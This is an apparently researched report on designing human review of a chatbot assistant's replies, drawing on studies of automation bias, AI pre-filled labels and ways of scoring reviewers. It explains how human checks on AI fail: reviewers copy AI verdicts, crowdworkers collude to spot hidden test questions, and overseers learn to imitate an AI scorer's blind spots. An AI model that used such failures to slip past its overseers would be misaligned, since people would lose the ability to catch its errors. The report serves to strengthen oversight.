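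Showing evidence alone also helped less as raters gained practice. In a later wave from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered overall accuracy on them. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later. The effect also depends on the strength of the assistant, which here was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model far behind current ones. A current assistant would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to recognise from the evidence it selected.

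For some rules, the assistant also can't show evidence without implying a verdict. To check for an invented price, it can display the price list and let the reviewer compare. To check for a patronising reply, it can only highlight a sentence, which implies that something is wrong with it. The company would need to test whether highlighting influences reviewers as advice does before treating it as neutral.

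### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

Reviewers who must record a verdict before they see the assistant's have to examine the reply themselves. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends testing this approach on overseers of AI, particularly on answers where the AI is highly confident but wrong.

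Showing the AI's verdict only after reviewers have made their own judgment takes longer mostly because they can't use the verdict as a shortcut. Across the ten fact-checking groups, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly one every four minutes. Suppose the company's reviewers work at that pace, disagree with the assistant on 10% of replies and spend two more minutes on each disagreement. For 1,000 replies, reviewing takes about 67 hours and the disagreements add about 3 more. But if seeing the verdict first would have cut each review to three minutes, the company also gives up a saving of nearly 17 hours. Before counting that saving as a benefit, the company should check whether reviewers got faster by reading more efficiently or by no longer reading closely.

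Recording an initial verdict doesn't guarantee that reviewers will reconsider it carefully. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a grade, their reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or they had another or an unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. If the company later uses reviewers' confidence to decide which replies to recheck, the assistant's agreement could raise a reviewer's confidence in a mistake they share and make a recheck less likely.

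Recording both verdicts lets the company see whether reviewers change their minds for good reasons. Suppose they disagree with the assistant on 100 replies and the assistant is right on 70 of them. If they switch on 60 of those 70 and on 10 of the other 30, they end up right on 80. Always switching would make them right on 70, and never switching on 30. If they had switched on 70 replies at random, they would have been right on only about 58, so the company can't tell from the switching rate alone whether they switched for good reasons. The first verdicts also give the company an ongoing record of unaided judgment, as long as reviewers take them seriously.

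Some systems use a lighter requirement. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool from Singapore's GovTech agency that shows reviewers an AI judge's suggested label but makes them select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". This is meant to reduce automation bias, but the three-week pilot with eight testers did not measure whether it did. Reviewers still see the suggestion before they choose, so they can copy it almost as easily as they could approve it.

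### Showing the AI's verdict on request

Letting reviewers ask for the assistant's verdict saves them from reading advice they don't need, but it relies on them knowing when they might be wrong. A reviewer who confidently misreads the refund policy won't ask for the verdict that could have exposed the mistake. Even agreement among several people can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that ranking answers by how much a committee agreed on them put a correct answer above a wrong one only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

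Requests also make the assistant's effect harder to measure. Reviewers will mostly ask about difficult replies, so comparing verdicts made with and without the assistant's opinion could make it look harmful even if it isn't. The company can avoid this by giving the request button to a random group of reviewers and comparing all their verdicts, including those made without using it, with the verdicts of reviewers who don't have the button.

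### When following the AI is correct

People can also make worse decisions by rejecting good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion". It shows up in the fact-checking study, where the AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences and unaided raters on 75.1%. Assisted raters did not beat the AI when they rated every sentence. On the low-confidence sentences where the AI was right, no display brought raters above 86% accuracy. Showing raters opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but did not help when one of the arguments was right, possibly because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

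Even when AI improves accuracy, automation bias can account for many of the remaining errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes affected fewer than 2% of readings, compared with a net gain of about 9 points, so removing the AI to prevent them would have made the diagnoses less accurate overall.

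A reviewer who can't tell which verdict is better supported should go with whichever source has been right more often in similar disagreements. The company can get that figure from the reference set if it calculates it separately for each rule and each direction of disagreement. The assistant might be nearly always right when it flags a price that a reviewer passed, but often wrong when it passes medical advice that a reviewer flagged.

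The harm each kind of mistake does also matters. Suppose reviewers flag 100 replies that the assistant passes, and the assistant is right about 75 of them. If a missed violation does four times as much harm as a false flag, dropping all the flags would let through 25 violations, as harmful as 100 false flags. Keeping them would mean only 75 false flags. So even though the assistant is usually right about these replies, the reviewers should keep their flags unless closer examination gives them a reason not to.

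The company can use the AI's verdict directly where the AI is reliably better, and send reviewers only the replies on which they improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues did this by accepting the AI's verdict whenever its confidence exceeded 62% and sending the remaining 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they scored, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

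This division of labour works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by routing questions between people and AI, and on their deception datasets the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The company should therefore check confidence against the reference set for each rule before using it to decide which replies skip human review. It should also keep sending reviewers a random sample of the replies on which the assistant is most confident.

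The best arrangement for the reviewer pool will probably differ by rule. If the assistant proves almost perfect at comparing quoted prices with the price list, having reviewers recheck every price would waste time and could introduce errors. For possible medical advice, reviewers could see the relevant policy passage and the customer's question, but not the assistant's verdict. For tone, where even a highlighted phrase reveals the assistant's opinion, reviewers should commit to a verdict before seeing any of the assistant's output.

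## Decide whether annotators start from AI-written labels

A company that needs thousands of labelled replies may have the assistant label every reply first, then ask reviewers to approve or change each label. Engineers call this pre-annotation. According to *DALL* (2026), which describes a labelling tool, people who label data increasingly validate or correct a language model's labels. Pre-annotation is the strongest form of showing the AI's verdict first, because the answer is already filled in and accepting it takes the least effort. Its effects also last longer, because the company then uses the approved labels to build and test AI systems.

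### Where the approved labels go

AI-written labels can become training data. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had a large model label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, then trained four smaller models on the results. Two annotators checked the large model's labels on 40 text fragments and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the annotators went back to correcting visible labels for another 160 fragments. That may have been a sensible choice, but 40 fragments is a small sample to base it on.

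Researchers also use approved labels as answer keys. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, a model labelled the cognitive biases that the agents' messages exploited. Two annotators marked the labels they thought were wrong, and the researchers reversed those labels. The model then scored 94.7% and 96.0% against the two corrected sets. Accuracy calculated this way is the share of labels that an annotator did not object to, so any error the annotator overlooked counts as a correct answer.

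A third use is deciding which automated judges to trust. The evaluation tool that Tan and colleagues describe compares three candidate judges with the labels that reviewers chose after seeing an AI judge's suggestions. Candidates that match the reviewers well enough then score answers automatically by majority vote. If a candidate resembles the judge that wrote the suggestions, each suggestion a reviewer copies helps that candidate qualify.

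### What 410 annotators did with suggested labels

Schroeder and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccine decisions in New York, and selected every theme that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

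A control group saw no suggestions. The other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a list of "suggested tags" below the excerpt, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or tags already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

Suggestions saved no time, although the researchers had expected them to. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions, 78 or 79 with a list from GPT-4 and 66 with highlighted tags. Those who received suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

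Seeing GPT-4's suggested tags changed workers' labels a great deal. Among unaided workers, 40% of those tags got majority support, compared with 81% to 87%, depending on the form, among workers who had seen them. Telling workers that the tags came from AI did not prevent this. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the tags. Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only 4 excerpts, but workers whose form listed the suggestions found it in 19.

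The researchers then graded the models against both sets of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was on a theme about health education, where GPT-4 went from 0.20 to 0.76. On a theme about life after the pandemic, GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both sets.

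Some of the increase may be real, because suggestions can remind people of labels they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes annotators who labelled over 10,000 texts for clues about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. An expert rechecked texts on which the annotators and the model disagreed. The labels the annotators had applied were nearly always right, but they had missed many cases of most labels, often about half. Checking only disagreements exaggerates how much people miss. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not tell useful reminders from mistakes that workers copied. Telling them apart requires a judge who compares assisted and unaided labels without knowing which is which.

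### Did the accepted suggestions make the labels worse?

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran such a comparison on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Researchers in that field had been correcting machine output since the early 1990s. At that time the Penn Treebank project, which built a large collection of grammatically labelled English, reported that correcting machine output was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labelling from scratch.

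Berzak and colleagues had five MIT students with months of experience in grammatical labelling label 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second corrected them. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to one another. The students didn't know whether the labels they were correcting came from a person or a program. The researchers then graded both parsers against all three sets of corrected labels.

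| Answer key | Turbo parser's accuracy | RBG parser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written and corrected by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by people | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by people | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human-written key, but each clearly outscored the other when the key came from its own output. A company that compared two assistants using labels from the one it already had would therefore favour that one. Each parser also scored slightly higher against the key from the other parser's output than against the human-written key, probably because the two parsers tend to make some of the same choices.

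The fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin. The rankings favored the human-written labels in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed, that share rose to between 74% and 85%. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, the rankings showed little or no preference. Students had therefore accepted mistakes that someone starting from scratch would often have avoided, especially mistakes peculiar to one parser.

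To prevent passive approval, the interface made students delete a marker on each word before they could accept the word's labels unchanged, but the bias still appeared.

### Which wrong suggestions get through

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task with definite right answers. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They measured *undercorrection*, the share of wrong figures a person accepted, and *overcorrection*, the share of correct figures a person rejected. For both measures they used only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

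The experiment varied three things at random. Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer figures, so they left more wrong figures uncorrected and changed fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between workers. The extra typing seems mainly to have made people require stronger evidence before rejecting a figure. If the company makes reviewers write a justification for "violation" but not for "no violation", it should expect more violations to reach customers.

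Three wrong figures at the start did not make workers more vigilant, and the bonus had no meaningful effect either. The researchers suggest that workers were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The pattern of errors fits the first explanation. Workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions count, and a bonus won't help someone who doesn't understand those rules. This result comes from a single small prize in a ten-table task, so it is weaker evidence of how people respond when their monthly pay depends on accuracy.

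Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a survey that seemed unrelated to it. Those who liked AI and automation less accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who tended to reject them, so sceptics may not be better reviewers when most suggestions are correct. Suppose a trusting reviewer accepts 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 10% of correct ones, while a sceptic accepts 20% and rejects 25%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 78% of the time and the trusting reviewer 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the trusting reviewer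 89%. The sceptic still catches more of the wrong suggestions, so the company has to weigh that benefit against the additional correct suggestions the sceptic rejects.

Response times would not have revealed the problem. Workers averaged 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right. The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Many workers would probably have misread the hardest tables on their own.

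### Why the results differ

*Suggestion quality* explains some of the more encouraging findings. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to sort tweets by their attitude to pandemic measures. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, the group without suggestions was right 71% of the time, the group with suggestions from a fixed model 91%, and the group whose model retrained on each student's own answers 83%. The researchers concluded that students remained critical, because they corrected many suggestions and their acceptance rate for the fixed model barely changed, from 73% in the first round to 72% in the second. The researchers excluded the labels of one student who accepted almost every suggestion in under a second per tweet.

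However, the 60 test tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The model suggested the expert's label on 97% of the test tweets, but its accuracy on tweets it had not trained on was only 68%. A student who copied every suggestion would have scored higher than the assisted students did, and the test contained almost no wrong suggestions. The experiment shows that good suggestions can help novices, but we can learn little from its accuracy figures about what happens when suggestions are bad. The corrections that students made on other tweets are better evidence that they were paying attention.

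Results vary even within grammatical labelling. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from a highly accurate parser's output made annotators faster and more consistent without lowering quality. Berzak and colleagues used parsers trained on ordinary web text to label essays by language learners, and this mismatch probably made the parsers' suggestions worse.

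Very poor suggestions can be less dangerous than fairly good ones, because annotators soon see they have to check everything. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) asked five trained annotators to label the concepts that words in news broadcasts evoke, both alone and with a program's suggestions. The annotators accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged. They used an average of 81 different concepts per document with suggestions, compared with 68 alone. But the suggestions saved only 2 of 15 minutes per sentence, and seven of the twelve documents took longer with them.

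*The task* matters because even a person who checks every suggestion may end up agreeing with it when several labels seem reasonable. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Participants' confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's usual rating. The odds that they would change their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

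Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by AI suggestions when several labels could fit. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. With suggestions, they worked through 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Their agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

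Earlier in the same study, the experts chose the topics. Two who started from GPT-4's list settled on 12, and two who started without a list settled on 27. The four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely, including policing and surveillance. If the company asks the assistant to draft its categories of violation, reviewers may never think of the ones it leaves out. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with only four experts, but in every interview, agreement with GPT-4 was higher when the expert had seen its suggestions.

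Pre-filled labels are therefore safer for invented prices than for tone, where the approved labels may mostly record the assistant's opinion.

### How unchecked labels inflate agreement

Suppose reviewers adopt a share *a* of the assistant's labels without checking them, and agree with the rest at a rate *p*. Every unchecked label matches the assistant by definition, so the company will measure:

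agreement = a + (1 − a)p

If p is 0.60 and a is 0.50, measured agreement is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80. Reviewers would reject two labels in five if they judged every reply themselves, but the company records them rejecting only one in five.

| Share adopted unchecked (a) | Measured agreement if p = 0.60 | Measured agreement if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
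| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Accepting AI-suggested labels without checking them inflates the scores of weak assistants the most. If each assistant supplies the suggestions in its own test and annotators accept half of them unchecked, a real difference of 30 points between two assistants appears as 15. A company choosing between them could easily decide that the better one isn't worth its price.

The formula also works in reverse. If the company has reviewers label a random set of replies without suggestions, it can measure p directly. It can then compare p with m, the agreement it measures on replies with pre-filled labels:

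a = (m − p) / (1 − p)

If *m* is 0.80 and *p* is 0.60, *a* is 0.50. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the rise from 40% to between 81% and 87% would correspond to an *a* of roughly 0.68 to 0.78. The comparison is loose because their figures describe majority votes, not individual decisions.

The calculation assumes that reviewers skip replies at random. If they skip mainly easy replies, the inflation is smaller. Suppose they skip half the labels and would have agreed with 90% of those, but agree with only 30% of the labels they check. Their true agreement is still 0.60 overall, but the company measures 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65. However, reviewers who do check a label may be anchored by it, which raises measured agreement. The estimated *a* is therefore better read as the size of the distortion than as the share of labels nobody read.

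Agreement between reviewers also rises, so it can't serve as an independent check. Suppose two unaided reviewers would each agree with the other, and with the assistant, on 60% of replies. If each then adopts the assistant's label on a random half of the replies, both will adopt it on a quarter of them and agree on 60% of the rest. Their agreement rises to 70%, although neither judges any better.

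A second AI model isn't a safe substitute for unaided people either. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 research questions. Their agreement was 0.60 on the same chance-corrected scale as before, while two human raters working independently reached only 0.17. The models' agreement alone would have made the labels look reliable, even though the human raters did not apply the categories consistently. The study recommends using fewer categories with firmer criteria, and measuring agreement between people before grading any judge against the labels.

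### Keep some labels free of the assistant's influence

The firmest rule is to show annotators no suggestions on evaluation data. As with the reference set, this covers any reply that the company will use to test the chatbot, compare assistants or approve an automated judge. Pre-filled labels are easier to justify for training data, where a larger set may be worth some copied errors, as long as the company tests the resulting model on labels made without suggestions.

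The second measure is to keep a random *blind subset* in every batch with pre-filled labels, which annotators label without seeing the AI's suggestions. This shows how far the suggestions are shifting the labels and how hard the task is for people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 AI responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the AI judge's. On one of the harder distinctions, the two experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.54, and the AI judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.52. Without the second expert's labels, the researchers might have attributed the judge's score to a flaw in the judge rather than to a distinction that people also found hard.

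If unaided labelling takes 50% longer, as Langner and colleagues found, then having annotators label a tenth of the replies without seeing the AI's labels adds only about 5% to the total time.

On the other replies, reviewers should select a label instead of clicking "approve", as they do in the tool by Tan and colleagues. This makes it harder to accept a label by accident, but the marker in the grammar experiment suggests it won't stop reviewers from following a plausible suggestion. The company can test the effect by giving a random half of reviewers an approve button and comparing how often each half accepts labels it knows are wrong. Every choice should also take the same effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues propose having one group decide whether a label is wrong and another supply the correction, so that nobody can avoid work by approving.

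The company can still use the assistant to find what people miss. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's labels only after they had made their own, and an expert then settled disagreements. For evaluation data, the company's expert should see the two labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model. The company should also record whether the reviewer saw a suggestion before choosing each label, so that nobody later moves a pre-filled training label into a test set.

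## Choose the standard against which overseers are scored

So far the company's scorer has compared each reviewer's verdict with its own. It could instead use the reference set as the standard, or the verdicts of other reviewers who read the same reply. The choice determines which verdicts score well, and therefore what reviewers learn to do.

### Known answers

Scoring against known answers rewards reviewers for being right, provided the answers are correct and reviewers can't tell which replies are tests. Employers on crowdsourcing platforms, which pay many people small sums for short tasks, commonly mix "gold questions", whose answers they already know, into the ordinary work and reject workers who miss too many.

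Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who cooperate can identify hidden gold questions. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so employers reuse a small set, and these come up more often than other questions. Workers who compare the questions they have seen can work out which are probably tests, even if the tests look exactly like ordinary questions.

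The researchers simulated the consequences using the logs of a real job with 76,183 judgments by 230 workers, assuming that everyone shared information and answered only the questions that looked like tests. After a learning phase, workers saved about half their time. Their measured accuracy fell by only 4% and stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working, so the employer would hardly have noticed that they were ignoring half the questions. The researchers estimate that the savings would be negligible if only a tenth of workers joined, but a dozen reviewers with a group chat could organise such a scheme more easily than strangers on a platform.

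Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people who sorted product reviews, some saw an accurate flag on every gold question. They spent longer on the flagged questions but did no worse on the others. Their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without flags. Unreliable flags made no measurable difference. But the employer supplied the flagging tool, and workers who built one themselves to save time might use it differently.

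Another option is to mark the tests openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that combining tests at the start with regular tests later kept quality significantly higher than either alone. Openly marked tests show what reviewers can do when they try, so they can't replace hidden ones as a measure of everyday work.

Known answers work best for rules like the ban on invented prices, because a gold question needs an objective, unambiguous answer. For tone, the company will be tempted to include only blatant cases, and a reviewer who spots open insults but misses subtle condescension will then get full marks. The set of gold questions also becomes outdated when the chatbot starts making new kinds of mistakes.

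### Agreement with other reviewers

Scoring overseers by how often they agree with their peers requires no answer key, but it rewards them for giving the verdict their colleagues are likely to give. That verdict is usually correct if most reviewers understand the rule and make their mistakes independently. If most misunderstand the rule, the score penalises those who apply it correctly. Suppose only 30% of reviewers realise that a dosage suggestion phrased as a question is still medical advice. A reviewer who flags such a reply will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, while one who passes it will match 70%.

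Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, used peer agreement to screen crowdworkers who estimated how long people who posted tweets would stay in a city. They repeatedly discarded the work of the person with the lowest competence score, which a statistical model infers from how people's answers relate to one another, until chance-corrected agreement reached at least 0.6. Final agreement averaged 0.68. Because they removed workers until agreement was high, that figure isn't evidence that the remaining labels are correct. The screened human labels matched the combined labels of four AI models on only 36% of tweets, so at least one of these groups was often wrong despite its internal agreement.

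Peer scoring is easy to game. Workers can agree on an answer in advance or, if one verdict is much more common than the other, always give that verdict. The unaided reviewers from the start of this report caught 40 of 50 violations among 1,000 replies and wrongly flagged 60 clean ones. If their mistakes are independent, two such reviewers will agree on about 87% of replies, but someone who passes everything without reading it will agree with each of them on 90%. Chance-corrected agreement fixes the second problem, because a reviewer who always gives the same verdict scores zero.

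*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that an employer can identify good items even when most raters are unreliable and working together, as long as some raters are reliable and the employer judges a few items personally. A company that relies on peer scores should therefore still have its experts judge some of the replies.

### Agreement with an AI

An AI can label every reply, so it can score all of a reviewer's work without the company paying a second person to read it. For example, in *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had students match phrases in car adverts with entries in the manufacturer's list of features for that car. Before scoring anyone, they compared a version of Google's Gemini with the students and found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 on 1,301 records. Pairs of students reached 0.64 on a separate, much smaller sample. The researchers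 concluded only that the AI was as reliable as one more human annotator.

The AI then re-annotated all 5,440 records, and the researchers scored 44 annotator identities against it. They had preregistered a rule to flag an identity only if it scored poorly against both the AI and other students. Few students had judged the same records, so the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two identities based on the AI comparison alone: a pilot session (6 records, agreement 0.03) and an annotator (24 records, agreement 0.23).

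They checked all 30 records by hand and found that both identities had clearly misread the task, for example by linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. After they replaced these records with the AI's labels, agreement between the human labels and the AI rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement among the students did not change.

The manual check is good evidence that an AI can help to find people who have misunderstood their instructions. The rise in agreement is not evidence of better quality, because removing the people who disagree most with the AI and inserting its labels would raise agreement even if the AI were wrong. The manual check also covered only the two removed identities, so it could not reveal annotators who scored well because they shared the AI's mistakes. The researchers scored the students after the work was finished, so the students could not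 adapt to the scorer, whereas reviewers who get a score every month can.

Scores like these also depend on who gets the difficult cases. The AI and the students chose exactly the same features on 82% of records with no matching feature, but on only 14% of records with four or more. A student who got many records with four or more matching features would have looked worse than equally skilled classmates. The company should therefore assign replies to reviewers at random, or compare scores only on similar replies.

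### How much a reviewer gains by conforming

Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of replies correctly, the scorer judges 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765) and, since there are only two possible verdicts, when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015). The reviewer's score, which is the rate of agreement, is therefore 78%. In 1,000 replies they disagree on 220, and the reviewer is right about 135 of those, so most of the verdicts that lower the reviewer's score are correct.

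Suppose the reviewer stops judging whether a reply breaks a rule and instead predicts the scorer's verdict, succeeding 95% of the time whether the scorer is right or wrong. The reviewer's score rises from 78% to 95%, but accuracy falls to 81.5%, which is worse than either the reviewer or the scorer working alone. The share of the scorer's errors that the reviewer contradicts falls from 90% to 5%.

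| Reviewer | Score (agreement with the scorer) | Accuracy | Share of the scorer's errors contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with independent errors | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Honest, never wrong | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Honest, but wrong only where the scorer is also wrong | 95% | 90% | 33% |
| Predicts the scorer's verdict | 95% | 81.5% | 5% |

Honest improvement can raise the score to 85% at most, so a flawless reviewer scores ten points below one who imitates the scorer. The third reviewer isn't trying to game the score but does just as well as the imitator. If low scorers lose their jobs, the company will gradually be left with reviewers who share the scorer's blind spots, even if nobody changes how they work.

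The company can also use the calculation to tell when high agreement is a warning sign. A reviewer who agrees with the scorer more often than the scorer is right on similar replies must share some of its mistakes. For example, if the scorer is right about 85% of replies, a reviewer can agree with it on 95% only by repeating at least two-thirds of its errors. The company can't tell from the score alone whether the reviewer is conforming or honestly making the same errors.

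How strongly reviewers respond to this incentive depends partly on how well they can predict the scorer's verdicts. Prediction is easier if they see which of their own verdicts lost marks, or if their assistant is built on the same model as the scorer. If the scorer's errors are harder to predict than its correct verdicts, a reviewer who imitates the scorer will contradict more than 5% of those errors.

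### Comments without a grade

An AI can also comment on people's judgments without comparing them with its own answer. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. They randomly assigned papers to three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted comments on it. Most were requests to make a vague criticism more specific. Some were requests to rephrase an unprofessional remark, or pointers to a passage in the paper that might already answer the reviewer's question.

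The AI did not see the scores reviewers had given the papers. Only the reviewers and the conference's programme chairs could see its comments. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which played no part in decisions about papers.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The average length grew by 14 words more than in the control group across all reviews selected for feedback, including those where the reviewer ignored it. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. However, those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to favour longer reviews.

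The reviewers' opinions of the papers barely changed. Slightly more of those who received feedback edited a score before authors replied (8.1% against 7.5%), but the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either, at 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest. The trial can't show whether the scores became more accurate, because there were no known correct scores to compare them with. It does show that AI feedback can change how people explain a judgment without noticeably pushing the judgment in one direction. In the reviewer pool, an AI could similarly ask a reviewer to name the rule a reply breaks, without revealing its own verdict.

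### When the AI is the better judge

Conforming to the AI does less harm, and may even help, if the AI is more accurate than the people it scores. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers. The human reviews were unusually good. They came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing who had written each review.

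The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. To check whether the AI judge favored AI prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They did not measure whether either kind of review improved the authors' papers. The experts were asked for constructive suggestions, not a decision on publication, so the result concerns the quality of comments more than the accuracy of verdicts.

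Other evidence is more mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* *(2026)* found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than an individual human review did, but this advantage largely disappeared after controlling for review length. It concluded that the AI's main value was breadth, not better judgment. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* *(2026)* reports that authors and committee members at a large AI conference rated AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors.

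By the earlier calculation, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and switches to predicting the scorer with 95% success becomes more accurate only if the scorer is right more than about 94.4% of the time. If the scorer is right 98% of the time, the reviewer's accuracy rises to 93.2%, and the reviewer judges the chatbot's violations more accurately than before. But the company could get 98% accuracy by using the scorer's verdicts directly. It would also lose nearly all of its human check on the scorer, because the reviewer would contradict only 1 of the scorer's 20 errors in every 1,000 replies, while an independent reviewer would contradict 18.

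### Test the AI before it scores anyone

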